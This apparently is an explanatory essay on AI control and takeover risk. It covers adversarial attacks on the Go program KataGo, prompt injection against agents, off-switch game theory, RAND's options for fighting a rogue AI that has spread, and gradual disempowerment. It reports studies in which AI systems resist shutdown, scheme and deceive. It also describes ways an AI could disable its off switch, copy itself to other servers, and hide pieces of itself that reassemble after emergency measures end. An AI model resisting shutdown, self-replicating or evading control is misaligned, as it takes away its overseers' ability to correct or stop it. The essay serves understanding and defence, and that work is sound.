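In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained the ring. By May 2023, the adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair. The first, which KataGo's developers were already using, was to train the program on examples of the attack. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for a new way to win and the defender learned to stop it. The third was to build a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each resulting program.

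| Repair | Positions explored per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on examples, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on more examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

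The attacker that won 91% of its games used a new trick, which made KataGo give away two stones for no reason. All the other attackers used some version of the ring. The rings differed in size, position and contents, but a human can defend against any of them about as easily as the original. KataGo repeatedly learned to stop one version of the ring without learning to stop rings in general.

The repairs did make the attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, and they think a Go program might become fully secure if it trained against enough different attacks. But in the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them.

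Today's AI agents, which use language models to read documents and operate other software, have a comparable weakness called prompt injection. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and the agent obeys it. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The defender got almost steadily better at resisting attacks it hadn't met in training. But *AutoDojo* (2026) points out that an attacker can wait to see which defence is in place, then search for a way past it. The best protection it found was to restrict the sources an agent may use for the details of its actions, instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

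People trying to stop a misaligned agent of today's kind would therefore have a fair chance of finding something that confuses it. They have the advantage of moving last, as the attackers of KataGo did. A superintelligence could remove that advantage by looking for its own flaws, much as Tseng and colleagues did for KataGo, and fixing them before anyone else found them. It might still miss some, but people would have to find one of those, perhaps on the first attempt.

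### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

A machine doesn't need to fear death to resist being turned off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses a mathematical model to examine what kind of robot would still let a human switch it off.

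In their game, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. If it acts, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it waits, a well-informed human will allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or +6. The robot should leave the switch alone, because the human's decision reflects information the robot lacks.

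A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 gains nothing by asking a human first, because it gets +10 if it acts and at most +10 if it asks. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot does worse by asking.

| Robot's belief | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait for a human who is always right | Wait for a human who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | −2 | 0 | +6 | +4.6 |
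| Certain of +10 | +10 | 0 | +10 | +9 |

If the human is wrong a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 14e to the uncertain robot. Waiting is better than switching itself off as long as e is below about 43%, so this robot would accept even a rather poor supervisor. The certain robot would disable its switch if it expected the human to make any mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that, if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether its action would turn out good or bad. If the human is imperfect, whether the robot should wait depends on how its uncertainty compares with the human's unreliability. For example, they argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

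Later work showed how hard it would be to give a robot the right amount of uncertainty about what humans want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain would ask permission so often that it would be useless. *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains that if the robot has another way to find out what the human wants, it may prefer to disable the switch and gather the information itself before deciding.

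Even a perfectly rational human may not be able to keep an AI under control if it has information she lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a deletion program that works on just one of them, and only the AI has the information to tell which one. All four combinations are equally likely.

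| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| Her computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she should allow the program only when she has the new system, because on the old one she would lose 1 point on average. The average result is then +1. The AI can raise this to +1.75 by running any program for the old system without asking and asking only about programs for the new one. A helpful AI would therefore bypass her half the time for her own good.

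The problem disappears if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed. That is easy here, but a superintelligence might know more than anyone could take in. Simple fixes can also backfire. Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the human more information made the AI defer to her less.

All these robots want what the human wants, which a misaligned AI by definition does not. An AI that cares only about making paperclips learns nothing about how to make more of them from a person's decision to switch it off, so it has no reason to wait for that decision. The off-switch game is therefore a guide to building a machine like GAIA in *Horizon Zero Dawn*, which asked for an override, but it gives no reason to expect HADES to ask for one. Other designs might not need the machine to be uncertain. According to *The Veto Variable*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed an AI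 with no preference between running for a long time and running for a short one.

Researchers have seen AI systems resist shutdown in tests, as Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. For now, the owner of a data centre can cut its power even if the AI resists. But a widely used model runs in several data centres, and a rogue AI would quickly copy itself to any other servers it could reach, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) explains.

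### Fighting an AI that has spread

It would be too late for an off switch if a dangerous AI were already running on computers all over the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do in that case, quickly and without other countries' help. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise suggested some of the same measures, but Vermeer works out what each would require.

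The most drastic option is to create electromagnetic pulses by exploding nuclear warheads in space. At full strength, a pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal sides would cut the pulse's strength tenfold, and large data centres often have similar protection. Each warhead would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 warheads to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

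Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. The electromagnetic pulse would probably do more damage to power lines than to well-shielded computers, so people might lose the electricity and communications they needed to keep fighting while the AI recovered from backups.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but there is no single place to do it. One approach is to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them American. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies ran out. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

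Governments could also cut the internet's physical connections. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks join, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Some routes would survive, including satellites and companies' private cables. Even a complete shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise that without the internet.

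Vermeer thinks the most promising weapon is other AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. It would have a big advantage because people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to run on stolen machines. But a program that could beat a rogue AI might need so much independence that people would lose control of it too.

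Vermeer concludes that in the worst case the existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, so preventing the crisis is extremely important. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and anything that needed allies. He says local measures would probably be better if people knew where the AI was.

Gruetzemacher's framework covers a wider range of cases. It separates those where people could regain control, but only with extremely heavy losses, from those where they could not regain it at all. In the first kind, people would start by taking away the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that the AI needs to operate, beginning with the smallest measure that might work. Isolating one data centre does little harm, but shutting down power grids could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. Like the Crucible in *Mass Effect 3*, a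 shutdown on that scale could defeat the enemy and still be a catastrophe.

People would then have to make sure the AI was gone before they turned everything back on. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that has hidden pieces of itself on phones and home computers, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the pieces when it detects that the emergency measures are ending. The AI would then be able to try again, as players can in a game, knowing how people had fought it the first time.

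The best time to act would be just after an escape, when a capable AI still depends on a few computers that people can identify. Players in one run of the AI 2027 exercise thought they had missed this chance by taking months to shut everything down. Real institutions might also be slow, since Somani and colleagues found no agreed threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

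### The case that people would lose

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that human-level ability, without superintelligence, would be enough for AIs to defeat humanity if there were as many of them as people and they worked together to take power. He calls this "a civilization-level problem" and compares the result to the *Terminator* films without the time travel or the human victory.

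A misaligned AI might outnumber the people opposing it, because software can copy itself much faster than people can have children. If an AI doubled its copies 33 times, one copy would become more than eight billion. It would run out of computers long before that unless people had built enough of them, but companies are building data centres as fast as they can. If copying preserved the AI's goal, the copies would also share it, while the countries opposing them would have to negotiate with one another.

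Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would win even from a weaker starting position. They can't say exactly how it would win, but an amateur playing Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves either and can still be confident that Carlsen will win.

This is a good reason not to feel safe just because nobody can describe the AI's plan. But skill can't make up for every disadvantage. Carlsen would lose to a good club player if he started without his queen and both rooks. An AI shut inside one laboratory, with no money, robots or allies, might be in a similar position. The outcome would depend on what the AI could already control when the contest began, which is partly up to people.

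### The case that people could win

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect people to keep adopting AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. If they are right, an AI wouldn't suddenly be in charge of hospitals and power stations, and people would have years to discover its faults and limit what it could do. But organisations adopt technology at different speeds. A hospital may wait for years of evidence, but a misaligned AI could gain a foothold through the few companies that don't wait.

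An AI would also struggle to run without people. Vermeer says that an AI would need several things to threaten humanity's existence: goals that led it to threaten people on a large scale, deep access to important physical and computer systems, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. He draws on a 2025 RAND study of extinction risk that he wrote with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. People currently make the chips and repair the power lines, so an AI that killed everyone would soon break down.

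That protects people from extinction better than it protects them from defeat. In *Colossus*, for example, humanity survives but has to obey the computer.

Gruetzemacher is more hopeful than most writers about resisting even a superintelligence, because people could rely on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can get around, rather than having to outwit it. For example, every robot could contain a chip that shut it down unless a human-controlled system regularly sent it coded permission to run. A power station could have a manual shutdown that no software could override. With enough safeguards like these, some takeovers that would now be irreversible might become reversible, though at great expense.

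*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that such defences would help against criminals or governments with an obedient superintelligence. But people would operate these defences, and an AI could try to persuade or deceive them. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan's locks kept Ava in until Caleb reprogrammed them. Most of these defences don't exist yet, so they are a reason to think people could win after a lot of preparation, not that they would win today.

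There may be little time to prepare. Gruetzemacher thinks the scheming and deception that researchers have already seen in tests could let the next, more capable generation of AI systems operate outside human control. But an AI that misbehaves in a test has not escaped, and developers have their best chance of beating a misaligned AI during testing, because they choose the conditions and can try again.

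### Losing without a fight

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it, which Gruetzemacher calls accidental loss of control. For example, many AI systems might react to one another faster than anyone could intervene, as automated trading programs do in a stock-market crash. An off switch could work well in such cases, because no AI would be trying to get around it. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when measurements leave the safe range.

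It can also happen over many years, a process Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call gradual disempowerment. Gruetzemacher describes people depending on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it, lose control of essential infrastructure, or can no longer agree to turn the systems off. Each step could be sensible. For example, a hospital might adopt an AI that diagnoses patients better than its doctors do, and after twenty years have few doctors who could take over. A government that wanted to switch off such systems would have to justify the additional deaths to voters.

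No AI in this story needs to be hostile or especially clever. There is no villain whose weak point people could look for, and no moment when they would know the final battle had begun. The automatic safeguards that stop a market crash wouldn't help either, because no measurement would suddenly leave the safe range.
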